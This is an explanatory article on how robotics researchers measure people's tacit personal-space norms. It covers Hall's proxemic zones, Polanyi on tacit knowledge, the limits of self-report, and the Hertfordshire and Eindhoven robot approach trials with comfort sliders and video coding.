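# What robot studies of personal space show about learning tacit social norms

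## Personal space, tacit norms and the ways comfort is measured

Personal space is the area around a person that others cannot enter without causing discomfort. People adjust it throughout the day, in queues, lifts and conversations, and rarely think about it. For example, a delivery robot might stop in front of a visitor in a hospital corridor, and she steps back. When a researcher asks where the robot should have stopped, she says "a bit further away" but cannot say how far. If the researcher insists on a number, she may give one that does not match the distance she has just stepped back to.

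She is following a tacit norm, a social rule that people follow and enforce but cannot state accurately. Anyone programming a robot to move among people needs that rule in a form a machine can use. Robot researchers have tried to find it by asking people, watching them and recording their bodily responses, but the three methods often give different results. The same difficulty has since arisen with language models, which also have to learn unwritten rules.

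### Hall's four zones

The American anthropologist Edward T. Hall coined the word proxemics for the study of how people use and regulate the space between themselves and others. In *The Hidden Dimension* (Hall, 1966), he described four zones that people keep around themselves. He identified them partly by listening for changes in voice. The linguist George Trager stood still while Hall talked to him from different distances, and they measured the gap whenever both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted. This gave eight distances, which Hall reduced to four zones, each with a close and a far phase, after further observing people in social situations. He also used other senses to set the boundaries. The warmth of another person's body fades at the edge of the intimate zone, and the personal zone ends about where two people with outstretched arms can still touch fingers.

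Hall measured in inches and feet. The metric figures below come from the conversions in *A Review on Human–Robot Proxemics*, a survey of the robot literature.

| Zone | Close phase | Far phase | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | under 15 cm (under 6 in) | 15–46 cm (6–18 in) | embracing, comforting, whispering |
| Personal | 46–76 cm (1.5–2.5 ft) | 76–122 cm (2.5–4 ft) | talk among friends and family |
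| Social | 1.2–2.1 m (4–7 ft) | 2.1–3.7 m (7–12 ft) | acquaintances, impersonal business |
| Public | 3.7–7.6 m (12–25 ft) | 7.6 m or more (25 ft or more) | speeches, public figures |

Hall compiled these numbers from observations of and interviews with healthy, middle-class adults, with no robots involved. Most were natives of the north-eastern seaboard of the United States, and many worked in business or the professions. He called the descriptions "only a first approximation" and warned that they did not represent even Americans in general. The distances also shrink with noise, dim light or anger. Later authors round the boundaries freely. For example, *Keeping social distance in a classroom while interacting via a telepresence robot* (Marmor, Leoste and colleagues, 2024) starts the public zone at 3.5 metres, slightly less than Hall's 12 feet.

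Hall thought that people sense distance mostly outside awareness, but one of his examples, taken from the journalist Theodore H. White's account of the 1960 presidential campaign, shows how firmly a norm can still hold. Once John F. Kennedy's nomination was certain, he walked into a cottage where his allies were waiting. The senior politicians in the room surged towards him, then all halted perhaps 30 feet away, though nobody had announced a rule. They crossed the gap only after Kennedy's brother-in-law came over to invite them.

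### Knowing a distance without being able to state it

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of this kind of knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) argued that knowledge is tacit when a person relies on it in order to attend to something else. A cyclist, for example, knows how to stay upright but cannot say how, and may cycle perfectly well with an entirely wrong theory of it. She relies on many small muscular adjustments in order to attend to the ride, and if she turns her attention to the adjustments, she rides worse.

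Recognition works in much the same way. A witness whose description of a suspect would fit millions of people may still pick him out of a line-up. Polanyi also cites experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. They came to expect the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were.

This gap between saying and showing matters for robots. The visitor in the corridor cannot say in metres how close the robot should come, but she can halt it at the right distance if she has a stop button. Her failure to say "one metre ten" might only mean that she is bad at judging metres, so a fair test of whether she knows her own norm has to let her show it. The test conditions also matter. Polanyi recalls that the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only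 from a film of him walking about. Someone looking at a drawing of a robot at various distances may likewise hesitate over a distance she would recognise with a real robot in front of her.

The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished two kinds of tacit knowledge that the cycling example conflates. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is held in the body. Collective tacit knowledge is held by a society, and includes what drivers in a particular city expect of a cyclist. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the collective kind as knowledge that emerges when groups form cultures at a scale that resists articulation. Personal space seems to draw on both kinds. Hall describes a bodily response, the strain in the eye muscles when a face comes too near. But a person could learn what distance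 counts as rude between strangers only by living among people who follow that norm. A sensor on the skin might detect the strain, but it could not, on its own, show what the society regards as proper.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, between explicit norms, such as laws, which people can put precisely into words, and implicit norms, such as conversational distance, which guide behaviour but are hard to put into words. People who share a culture mostly agree on whether a particular act breaks an implicit norm, and they frown at it or gossip about it, but they cannot state a consistent rule that explains their judgements. Leibo and colleagues model the mind on a large language model. An explicit norm is stored in memory and affects behaviour only when a person recalls it. An implicit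 norm is stored, through long repetition, in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. On this view, implicit norms change mainly through repetition and little through argument. The theory is a proposal about how minds work, and it uses conversational distance as an illustration.

Its claim that such norms cannot be articulated is also a strong one, because Hall did articulate this norm, at least roughly, in inches. Polanyi granted that a study of a cyclist's movements might discover how she keeps her balance, but held that she already knew how to do it without being able to explain it. So a patient observer may be able to describe a norm that the people who follow it cannot. Hall's table partly succeeds at this. It gives the distances for calm people in a quiet room and leaves readers to adjust for mood, noise and light using their own tacit sense.

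### Three families of measurement

Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, reviewed 114 papers on whether people feel safe around robots. They sorted the methods into questionnaires, direct input devices, behavioural assessment and physiological measurement. Questionnaires and input devices both collect what a person chooses to report, so it is simplest to group them together, which leaves three families of methods.

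A stated preference is what a person reports as preferred or comfortable, in words, on a scale or with a device. One common questionnaire, the Godspeed series, asks people to rate themselves on five-point scales, such as "anxious" to "relaxed" or "calm" to "agitated", usually after the robot has finished. A handheld comfort device lets them signal unease while the robot is still moving, so they don't have to recall it later. Questionnaires are cheap, and Rubagotti and colleagues found that several studies used nothing else.

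Observed comfort is comfort or discomfort that a researcher infers from visible behaviour, such as stepping back, looking away or tensing. The researcher usually films the session and codes the recording afterwards. A typical measure is the distance a person keeps from the robot, on the assumption that people stay further from what they trust less. Coding requires interpretation, however, because a person can step back out of fear or just to be polite and give the robot room to turn.

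A physiological signal is a bodily measurement, such as skin conductance, heart rate or pupil size, used as a sign of an inner state. Such signals are useful because participants cannot consciously control their sweat glands, but they are better at showing how strongly a person is aroused than whether the arousal is pleasant. In the literature up to 2020, Rubagotti and colleagues found no study that had recorded these signals around a plain mobile robot, a moving base without arms. They suspect this was because it is difficult to record people who are moving about. The gap is important because personal space matters most when a robot drives among walking people.

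The families of measures overlap slightly. Rubagotti and colleagues, for example, count gaze as a physiological measure, although looking away is also visible behavior.

The stop-distance method is harder to classify. The participant stands on a mark while the robot drives slowly towards her from some metres away. She says "stop" or presses a button when the approach starts to feel uncomfortable. The experimenter measures the remaining gap, repeats the run, often with a different speed or direction, and averages the readings. In the reverse version, the participant walks up to a stationary robot. Small details can shift the result. If the robot moves at half a metre per second and the participant takes half a second to react, the recorded distance is 25 centimetres too short, more than half the width of Hall's far personal phase.

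The method usefully lets people show a distance they could not name, but their choice is still deliberate. The participant knows that the test is about distance, watches for the first sign of unease and decides when it is strong enough to count, which nobody does in a hospital corridor. If Polanyi was right that attending to something changes how it works, she may stop the robot at a different distance from the one at which she would have stepped back without thinking. A stop-distance should therefore be classed as a stated preference, even though it looks like behaviour. It also marks only where discomfort begins, and a person who tolerates a robot at 80 centimetres might prefer it at 120.

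### Why people's accounts of themselves can be wrong

Stated preferences would settle most questions about personal space if people could reliably report what influences their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave the best-known reasons for doubting this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people often explain a choice by using a plausible theory of what would cause it, rather than by looking inward, and that their explanations are right when the theory happens to be right.

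In their most famous demonstration, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had any effect.

Two older experiments that Nisbett and Wilson discuss are closer to the robot's problem. In one, people agreed to sit through a second round of electric shocks. Those given only a flimsy reason showed weaker skin responses and learned better than those given a good reason, but they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful. In the other, people with a fear of snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which sped up before shocks and stayed calm for snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor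 than people who knew the sounds meant nothing, yet when asked directly they reported no less fear of snakes. In both experiments, people's reports did not show a difference that appeared in their bodily responses or behaviour. A coarse question about fear could have missed a small change, so neither result is conclusive.

The stocking study has drawn criticism for decades. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) similarly argued that participants' ideas of what the experimenter expected could explain the data. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objected that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the decision process. A shopper might be fully aware of deciding without knowing what caused the decision.

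That objection helps limit what the 1977 paper implies for robots. The stocking study concerns people's reports about *why* they chose as they did, so it gives little reason to reject a simpler report such as "I am uncomfortable now." A report that names a cause, such as "I stepped back because the robot was too fast," deserves more suspicion, though Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, as a fast robot is. Few people would think to mention the lighting, which by Hall's account also changes how close they stand.

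### Five explanations for a disagreement

Suppose the visitor from the corridor joins a study. She rates the robot's approach as comfortable, but the video shows her leaning away, and her skin conductance rises. Researchers should consider four more ordinary explanations before concluding that she was uncomfortable without being aware of it.

One of the measures may be unreliable. An electrode can slip, two people coding the same video can disagree about what counts as leaning, and the visitor might rate an identical approach "comfortable" on Monday and "neutral" on Tuesday. Researchers can check for this by repeating each measure and comparing the results. If the results are inconsistent, researchers shouldn't use them to dispute those of another measure.

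Two valid instruments can also measure different things. A person's skin conductance, for example, may rise because she finds the robot exciting. Distance can also reflect something other than comfort. Marmor and colleagues had 12 people steer telepresence robots, which are wheeled screens that carry a remote person's face and voice, up to someone in a classroom. They chose shorter distances than people normally keep, but their task included reading aloud from a menu in 12-point type that they saw through the robot's camera, and that alone could have led them to drive closer.

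The camera and the questionnaire may also disagree because the situation changed between the two measurements. The camera recorded the participant while the robot was approaching, and she answered the questionnaire after it had stopped and proved harmless. Both records could be accurate for the moment when they were taken. A handheld device removes most of this difference because she answers during the approach.

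Politeness is harder to rule out. The people who built the robot may be standing in the room, and she may not want to hurt their feelings or seem timid. In that case she knows that the robot came too close but chooses not to say so. She might admit it if she could answer anonymously or talk to an interviewer with no stake in the robot.

The remaining explanation is that she has a preference she cannot access. To show this, a researcher would need sound instruments that measure the same thing at the same moment, a participant with no reason to be tactful, and a mismatch that persists after she has had the chance to show her preference as well as state it. Of the five explanations, only this one implies that the person who follows a norm cannot put it into words, and it leaves open whether someone else could. Spangher and colleagues are similarly careful about preferences in written work. They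 call what their written criteria fail to capture a "gap" and do not claim to have proved that it is tacit knowledge.

The right explanation determines what an engineer should do next. If the visitor was being polite, a better way of asking will reveal the distance she prefers, and the engineer can program it into the robot. If she cannot access her own preference, no questionnaire will help, and the robot will have to learn from what she does.

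## Which side a robot should approach from: the Hertfordshire trials

Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire in England began by having a robot approach people and then asking them what they thought. They wanted to know whether a robot bringing something to a seated person should come from the front, the left or the right. They expected people to choose the front because many of the volunteers had never seen the robot before, and the researchers assumed they would feel safest if they could watch it the whole way.

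### The remote-control trials

*How May I Serve You?* (Dautenhahn, Walters and colleagues, 2006) describes two trials with nearly the same set-up. A seminar room served as a living room. Each participant sat in an armchair against the rear wall and imagined having come home too tired to fetch the TV remote. A PeopleBot, a human-sized, plainly mechanical robot, brought the remote in a basket hanging from its gripper. An operator drove the robot to each starting point, but it made the approach by itself, at up to 0.4 metres per second, and stopped about half a metre from the participant.

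The first trial was part of an evening's entertainment at an AI convention in 2005. Thirty-eight delegates volunteered and experienced each approach once, in front of spectators. The second was a laboratory follow-up with 15 people from the university, a mix of secretaries, students and computer science researchers, who experienced each approach twice. This time the experimenters made everyone sit up straight. They also put the television on the left for half the trials and on the right for the other half, in case people favoured the side it was on.

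The prediction was wrong. In the combined data, 59% of people preferred the robot to approach from the right, 28% from the left and 13% from the front, and 80% liked the front least. On a five-point comfort scale, approaches from the right averaged 4.15, from the left 3.76 and from the front 2.43.

Some participants called the frontal approach threatening, aggressive or intimidating, or worried that the robot would run into them. One complained that it was always looking at them. Others objected that they had to lean forward to reach the remote control. The robot's safety system stopped it short of the nearest part of the body, which was the feet if a participant had stretched out her legs. Participants also rated the front as the least practical of the three directions, so some of their dislike may have come from the difficulty of reaching the remote.

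The differences between men and women fit that reading. Women rated the front as more practical than men did (3.38 against 2.60 out of 5), and a smaller share of women named it their least preferred direction (67% against 90%). But someone who dislikes an approach for any reason may mark it down on every scale, so we cannot tell from the ratings which judgement came first. Dautenhahn and colleagues suggest another explanation, that women tend to face each other more than men do, and say it needs further study. They also warn that a robot with a longer arm might produce very different results.

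Handedness may also affect which side people prefer, though the trials could not settle the question. Several people said they preferred the right because they were right-handed. The researchers found no statistical link between handedness and preference, but only three of the 52 people who gave their handedness were left-handed, so a link would have been very hard to detect.

The results on stopping distance seem to conflict partly because the delegates at the demonstration gave one verdict on the distance overall, while the laboratory participants judged each direction separately. Of the delegates, 76% said that about half a metre was "about right" and only 5% said it was too close. In the laboratory, eight people (53%) said the robot came too close from the front, but nobody said so about either side, so only 18% of the 45 laboratory verdicts were "too close". The remaining difference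 could be chance in a small sample, or the delegates may have been less willing to complain in front of an audience.

The participants' judgements in the laboratory also show that half a metre can be too close when a robot approaches from one direction and acceptable, or even too far, when it approaches from another. Hall's zones give one range of distances for each kind of encounter, whatever the direction.

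The French half of the team, at the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, was building a route planner that could use these findings. It divides the floor into a grid and gives each cell three penalties. The safety penalty rises near the person, and the team shaped it to favour approaches from the side. The visibility penalty is low where she can see the robot by moving only her eyes, and higher where she would have to turn her head. The third penalty applies to places hidden behind furniture and is highest close to her, so that the robot does not suddenly appear beside her. The planner then searches for the route with the lowest combined penalty.

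### Chairs, walls and a stop button

The same group then moved its trials to a rented flat, because some participants in the conference room had felt judged by the researchers. *Methodological Issues in HRI* (Woods, Walters and colleagues, 2006) describes the trials, in which the robot brought snacks to 42 people, each of whom tried two of four settings. *'Doing the right thing wrong'* (Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2006) gives the most and least comfortable approach directions in each setting.

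| Position of the person | Most comfortable | Least comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Seated at a table | front left and front right | rear left and rear right |
| Seated in the open | front left and front right | straight ahead and from behind |
| Standing against a wall | front left and front right | straight ahead |
| Standing in the open | front left and front right | from behind |

Approaching at an angle from the front worked best in every setting. Approaching straight from the front worked worst for people against a wall, where the robot couldn't come from behind, and was among the worst approaches for people seated in the open. Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2007), in *Robotic etiquette*, concluded that a straight frontal approach is more acceptable to someone standing in an open area. They also found that the preference for an approach from the right is weak enough to ignore if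 the left is more convenient.

One possible reason is that a person in a chair or with her back to a wall cannot step out of the way as easily as a person standing in the open. The armchair in the first trials stood against a wall. These trials did not test that explanation, but a later experiment by the same group gives it some support.

In that experiment, reported by Syrdal, Walters and colleagues in *The Role of Autonomy and Interaction Type on Spatial Comfort*, a robot approached 33 seated people either straight on or at an angle from the front. Each person held a signalling device that stopped the robot in half the approaches and only recorded where they would have liked it to stop in the other half. People were more comfortable with the angled approach when they could not stop the robot, but about equally comfortable with both approaches when they could. This interaction between control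 and direction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but many participants wrote that they strongly preferred to be in control.

The paper says that the group's earlier studies had found "a clear preference for frontal approach directions", which could mislead anyone who knows the 2005 results. The difference is mostly in vocabulary. "Frontal" here includes the angled routes as well as the straight one. The angled routes probably resemble the "left" and "right" of the first trials, where one person liked the right because the robot stayed in view. Most participants still described the angled route as less threatening. A small minority preferred the straight one because it was more visible and predictable, which is close to the researchers' reason for their original prediction.

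The robot's purpose in approaching also had a statistically significant effect on comfort. People were least comfortable when the robot drove up for no reason, more comfortable when it came to take spoken commands, and most comfortable when it brought them something to handle. Several said they disliked not knowing what the robot was doing. This makes it harder to separate practicality from comfort in the remote-control trials. If people are more comfortable with an approach that makes sense for the task, an awkward handover could be part of why a frontal approach is uncomfortable.

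### Live and filmed approaches

The Hertfordshire group wanted to know whether films could replace some live trials, because live trials are slow. Its largest controlled live trial before 2006 had 28 participants and took about two months. Films can also reach more people, as in *Vid2Real HRI* (2024), which showed first-person robot videos to 385 people online but had only 26 people in its real-world replication.

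In *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006) had 15 people experience the remote-control approaches live and watch them on film with an actor in the chair. Half saw the film first. The film switched between a view of the whole room and the view from the chair. People's live and film answers agreed on the least preferred direction in 85% of cases, and on the most preferred direction in just under 60%.

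Both figures should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Seven of the 14 people who named a favourite both times chose the right in the live trial, six the left and one the front, and the totals for the film were the same. If their live and filmed answers had been unrelated, about 44% would still have matched. For the least preferred direction, nearly everyone named the front, so about 74% would have matched by chance. The film therefore reproduced the group's dislike of the front, but it poorly predicted which side a particular person would choose. Woods and colleagues think many people had no strong preference between left and right, in which case their answers might also have changed between two live trials.

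The 42 people in the flat saw live and filmed versions too. In *Evaluating the Behaviour of Domestic Robots Using Video-Based Studies*, Walters, Lohse and colleagues report close agreement between the two versions. They recommend film for pilot work but expect it to become less suitable as the person and the robot interact more. The experiment with the signalling device suggests one reason, since a viewer cannot stop a robot on film.

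### Personality and familiarity

The people in the flat also completed a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. Syrdal and colleagues found no consistent significant link between any trait and the preferred direction, but extraverts seemed to tolerate the unpopular approaches better. Among people seated at a table, those who scored low on extraversion gave the rear approaches an average comfort rating of 2.85 out of 5, while those who scored high gave them 3.55. Among those against a wall, the averages for the straight frontal approach were 3.20 and 4.00.

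The pattern appeared in all four settings but was not significant in groups of about ten. Syrdal and colleagues suggest that extraverts feel more secure in social situations and so mind a breach of the norm less. But the extraverts also rated the popular approaches slightly lower. At the table, they gave the angled frontal routes an average of 4.05, compared with 4.60 from the other participants. They may simply have cared less about direction, or avoided the ends of the scale. In an earlier study by the group, by contrast, more "proactive" people kept a greater distance from the robot. Syrdal and colleagues think the difference may be because participants controlled the distance in that study, whereas in the flat the robot came to about 20 centimetres regardless of what they wanted.

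Almost all of these people were meeting the robot for the first time. To see whether their reactions would last, the group had 12 of the 33 participants in the signalling-device experiment repeat it in the second and fifth weeks of a longer study. These participants rated the approaches as more comfortable in week five than in the first two sessions, but the change was not significant (p = 0.09). The differences between routes, purposes and levels of control also seemed to shrink, though with so few people Syrdal and colleagues could report this only as a trend. If these trends are real, some of the reactions in the earlier trials were to an unfamiliar machine, and the route could gradually matter less for a robot in someone's home. The group adds that first meetings still matter, because they may affect how people treat the robot later.

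### The shape of personal space

These trials tested a few directions at a fixed distance. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2021) varied both direction and distance, but with a robot that only drove past people. Twenty people stood still in a laboratory in Eindhoven while Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, passed in front of them, behind them or on either side. The distance between the centres of the person and the robot was 50, 70 or 90 centimetres. Another 21 people did the same with a wheeled vehicle of the kind used in warehouses, at distances 10 centimetres larger because the vehicle was wider. Participants in both groups rated their comfort from 1 to 7 after each pass.

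Passing behind was the least comfortable for both robots. With Pepper the average was 4.19 behind and 5.47 in front, and with the vehicle it was 4.87 and 5.36. Left and right hardly differed. Neggers and colleagues then fitted a curve to the ratings for each side:

C = 1 + a₀(1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

Here C is comfort and d is the passing distance. σ sets how quickly comfort rises with distance, and a₀ sets how far it can rise. For Pepper passing in front, a₀ is 6.15, so the curve levels off just above 7, the top of the scale. For Pepper passing behind, a₀ is 3.92, and the curve levels off at about 4.9. According to the fit, a pass behind at any distance is less comfortable than a pass in front at 70 centimetres. That cannot be true at ten metres, where nobody would mind the robot, but it suggests that the problem at 90 centimetres was more than a lack of space. Some participants said they could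 hear the robot and feel the floor vibrate but could not see where it was going.

Studies of people approaching people give a different shape, close to a circle. Hecht, Welsch and colleagues (2019), in *The shape of personal space*, paired 66 people by height and had one walk up to the other from eight directions, stopping where it felt most comfortable to ask the way. In this reverse version of the stop-distance method, the average distance was close to 1 metre all the way round, for example 1.00 metres from straight in front and 1.05 metres from diagonally behind. A second experiment with virtual figures also supported a circle, although it left out approaches from exactly in front and behind. Wögerbauer, von Castell and colleagues (2024), in *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction*, likewise found that direction made no difference to how close people wanted a simulated drone, but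 they varied it by only 15 degrees either side of straight ahead.

Hecht's participants and Neggers's were probably judging different things. In Hecht's first experiment, the walker chose the distance and could see the other person throughout. The person standing still could turn to look, and then rated how appropriate the distance was. Those ratings showed no significant objection to an approach from any direction, though Hecht and colleagues admit that people may have been tolerant out of politeness. In Neggers's Eindhoven experiment, the person standing still could not choose the distance, had to keep her shoulders straight, and was rating a robot that had no reason to interact with her. These differences mean that people may keep equal distances in every direction and still feel less comfortable with a robot behind them.

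Other stop-distance studies seem to contradict Eindhoven more directly. Hecht and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment by Leslie Hayduk in which people who were not allowed to look behind them let the experimenter come much closer from the rear than from the front. In a 2020 study by Yu, Xiong and Lee, summarised in officeinsight's *Research Design Connection*, Chinese participants also kept the largest distance in front and the smallest behind. But Hecht and colleagues point out that Hayduk's participants may just have noticed the experimenter later. Someone who cannot see what is coming may call "stop" late and still be uneasy the whole time, so a short stop-distance behind is compatible with a low comfort rating there. Some experiments have found that people want *more* space behind them, so the evidence on human approaches is mixed.

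The front was the worst direction for a seated person in Hertfordshire but the best for a standing one in Eindhoven. However, the Hertfordshire robot drove straight at people, while the Eindhoven robot crossed in front of them and carried on. Neggers and colleagues suggest using their comfort map in route planners, which makes sense for a cleaning robot passing someone. But if a robot were bringing the remote control to someone in an armchair, a planner using the same map would favour the space directly in front, the direction that 80% of the Hertfordshire participants liked least. To tell the two cases apart, a planner has to consider where the robot is heading as well as where it is.

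## Discomfort people report and discomfort observers see

In most of the approach trials, people rated the robot after it had stopped. The same Hertfordshire group had already tried, in the summer of 2004, to record people's comfort while a robot was moving around them. Koay, Walters and Dautenhahn (2005) describe the device they built for this in *Methodological Issues Using a Comfort Level Device in Human-Robot Interactions*. It was a small box, held in one hand, with a slider along one edge that ran from a happy face to a sad face. About ten times a second, the box sent the slider's position by radio to a computer as a number from 0 (most comfortable) to 255 (most uncomfortable).

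The group wanted an alternative to coding video, which Walters (2008) describes as laborious in *The Design Space for Robot Appearance and Behaviour for Social Robot Companions*. Observers typically note behaviour every second or so, and several of them have to go through the same hours of film separately and repeatedly to produce a reliable result. Even then, they may miss discomfort in a person who doesn't show much. Asking people to call out a number would have interrupted what they were doing, and moving a slider with one finger seemed easier.

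### A robot in the way

Twenty-eight adults from the university each spent about 50 minutes with a PeopleBot in a room furnished as a living room. In the first task, they memorised titles from a pile of books one at a time, walking to a whiteboard to write each one down. The researchers had arranged the task so that participants would cross paths with the robot as it moved about the room. In the second task, participants sat at a table copying out the titles, and the robot brought them a pen.

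The detailed results come from seven people doing the first task. Most of them disliked it when the robot blocked their path, moved behind them, or headed towards them on a collision course. One woman signalled discomfort as the robot came towards her, although it stopped and said "after you" when it detected her. She moved the slider back as soon as she had crossed its path. Some participants also disliked the clicking of the robot's sonar, which may have made it worse to have the robot behind them.

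Most of the seven felt uncomfortable when the robot came within 3 metres while they were working. In the remote-control trials a year later, most convention delegates thought half a metre was about right. No single comfortable distance could describe both groups. The delegates were sitting still and waiting for the robot to bring them something, whereas the people at the whiteboard needed to move around.

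### How often observers and participants agreed

In *Empirical results from using a comfort level device in human-robot interaction studies*, Koay, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2006) compared the slider recordings with video of the seven participants. Two researchers coded the video for visible discomfort in response to 12 robot behaviours. Their agreement was moderate to high, except in ambiguous situations involving the direction of approach.

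Participants signalled 58 uncomfortable states. Both coders identified about 18 of these (31%), and at least one coder identified about 37 (64%).

| Coders who saw the discomfort | States the participants had signalled |
|---|---|
| Both | 18 (31%) |
| Only one | 19 (33%) |
| Neither | 21 (36%) |

The two coders who watched the film agreed on 25 uncomfortable states, and participants also reported 18 of these (72%) on the slider. A robot that changed course only when both coders saw discomfort would have missed about 40 of the 58 states that participants reported. Acting on either coder's judgement would have caught twice as many as requiring both to agree, though presumably with more false alarms.

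Both percentages come from small samples. Even if every state were independent of the others, the 72% would be compatible with a true rate of about 52% to 86%, and the 31% with one of about 21% to 44%. The states were not independent, because seven people produced all of them, about eight each on average. One very expressive or very stoical participant could have shifted either figure considerably.

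### Discomfort that did not show

Two of the seven participants moved the slider towards the sad face when the robot went behind them, but otherwise carried on writing. Others in the same position glanced round at the robot or edged closer to the whiteboard. Koay and colleagues call this a visually hidden uncomfortable state. They concede that, with so few people, they cannot rule out accidental movements of the slider. But the film shows the two participants' hands moving it, and the same situation visibly bothered other people.

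That is fairly good evidence that they meant to signal discomfort, but weaker evidence that they felt it, since a person might mark the robot down because she thinks it shouldn't creep up behind people. The usual worry about questionnaires is that people answer politely, but here politeness could have suppressed visible reactions instead. Someone who would feel silly flinching from a robot in front of an experimenter may be willing to admit her unease with a small movement of her thumb. Whatever the reason, people who report discomfort without showing it are a problem for any robot that relies on visible reactions. A later robot, designed to learn distances from body movement, also got no usable signals from some people.

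Observers can also miss discomfort in people who appear to be coping well. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) reports an experiment at two sites in which people moved blocks around a cramped space shared with a robot. People at one site moved more smoothly and directly and got more done than those at the other, LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse, but reported significantly more discomfort. The paper's tentative explanation is that the robot at the first site was smaller, so people ignored it and reached around it, and it then got stuck near the places they needed to reach. The sites differed in other ways too, but an observer who judged comfort by how smoothly people moved would still have ranked them in the opposite order from the participants' reports.

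### The cost of reporting continuously

The slider gave the researchers information the film could not, but using it was an extra job for the participants. The researchers reminded them of it only a couple of times, and most forgot about it after the first task and left it on the table during the second. If the slider didn't move, the person could have been comfortable or thinking about book titles. The seven states that both coders saw and no participant signalled could be coding mistakes, or moments when someone was too busy to report.

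Holding the device also produced false reports. One man uncapped a whiteboard pen with both hands while still holding the device, and his finger pushed the slider. Koay and colleagues call such readings "phantom data".

The cameras also interfered with the radio link, which filled the recordings with random spikes. To remove them, the researchers found the largest jump between successive readings in each participant's practice session with the slider (51 points for one participant) and treated any larger jump during the trial as static. The uncomfortable periods that remained often matched difficult moments on the film, so the filter seems to have worked reasonably well. But a startled participant might move the slider faster than in practice, and the filter could then delete the reaction the researchers were looking for.

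They also never defined comfort. One participant might have used the sad face for annoyance at being held up and another for fear of being hit. An engineer would want to distinguish the two, since a robot can reduce annoyance by staying out of the way and fear by slowing down.

The choice of participants probably affected the agreement figures more than any of this. Koay and colleagues inspected all 28 recordings and kept the seven they considered very reliable, in which people had used the device consistently and moved it between very comfortable and very uncomfortable. This was reasonable for a first demonstration that the device could work, but it selected people who had reported plenty of discomfort. Coders might well have seen some of the other 21 flinch or step aside without touching the slider, so the 72% would probably have been lower for the whole group.

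Even the seven used the slider only to mark moments when they felt uncomfortable, although the researchers had hoped for a continuous record of rising and falling comfort. Koay, Zivkovic and colleagues (2006), in *Methodological Issues of Annotating Vision Sensor Data using Subjects' Own Judgement*, therefore replaced it with buttons. Nine people led a robot down a corridor and pressed "too close" or "too far". Each press lit a lamp in the camera's view, which marked the video automatically. Most people looked down at the device before pressing, which took their attention off the robot and could delay the report.

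Only one of the nine pressed "too close". The robot rarely got near anyone, because its top speed was 0.41 metres per second and people walk at about 1.36, so this is weak evidence that people don't mind a robot close behind them. The man who pressed the button had slowed down on his third run, apparently because he had realised the robot could not keep up, and it was then about 1.1 metres behind him. In the group's later *Robot to human approaches*, people used the device only to mark the approach distance they preferred, and the researchers matched each signal to a distance measured from the video.

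Other researchers have asked people at intervals instead. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), people rated their comfort from 0 to 10 after every short episode with the robot and said how it compared with before. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) uses data from a virtual warehouse where the software paused at random moments to display a rating screen. People rated the robot's competence and the clarity of its intentions, but the same method would work for comfort. Because people can't forget to answer a prompt, researchers don't mistake a missing report for contentment. However, prompts interrupt people, and a two-second fright could easily fall between them.

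Asking people about their comfort only at the end of a session loses more information than the slider reports do. In *The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale and Reactions to Robot Behaviour*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues report on what appears to be the same 28-person trial. Each participant met the robot twice. In one session it took straight, fast routes and treated the person much like any other obstacle, and in the other it slowed down near them and let them go first. Ratings given after each session did not differ significantly between the two styles. However, people who felt more negative about dealing with robots reported less comfort close to the robot in either style, with correlations of about 0.45. The slider reports may reflect those attitudes too, but they at least show which moments people objected to.

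### Is the slider the truth?

The slider records a stated preference, since participants had to notice a feeling, judge it and decide to report it. The 58 slider reports are therefore not necessarily a correct standard for scoring the coders. Any of the five explanations for a mismatch between measures could still account for the 21 states that neither coder saw.

Héraïz-Bekkis, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Movement Uncertainty Determines Human Discomfort in Co-worker Scenarios*, by contrast, regard discomfort as an automatic response, so they prefer to measure it through behaviour rather than self-reported scores. On that view, some of the 40 disagreements could be participants' mistakes. However, the Hertfordshire coders are a poor substitute for a direct measure of behaviour, because they too were making judgements and could see what the robot was doing. If coders and participants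 both believe that a robot on a collision course is unpleasant, they will tend to mark the same moments whether or not participants responded automatically. The coders may also have seen participants' hands moving the slider, which would have raised the agreement further.

A machine trained only on observers' ratings can fail to learn how users themselves feel. *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (Irfan, Miniota and colleagues, 2024) presents a scale for outside annotators to judge how much older adults enjoyed talking to a robot. It also describes an earlier system for rating telephone enquiries about bus times. Developers trained that system on three annotators' scores, and its ratings correlated highly with those scores but not with the callers' own satisfaction. A robot trained on the Hertfordshire coders' labels could likewise learn to avoid only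 the discomfort that other people can see.

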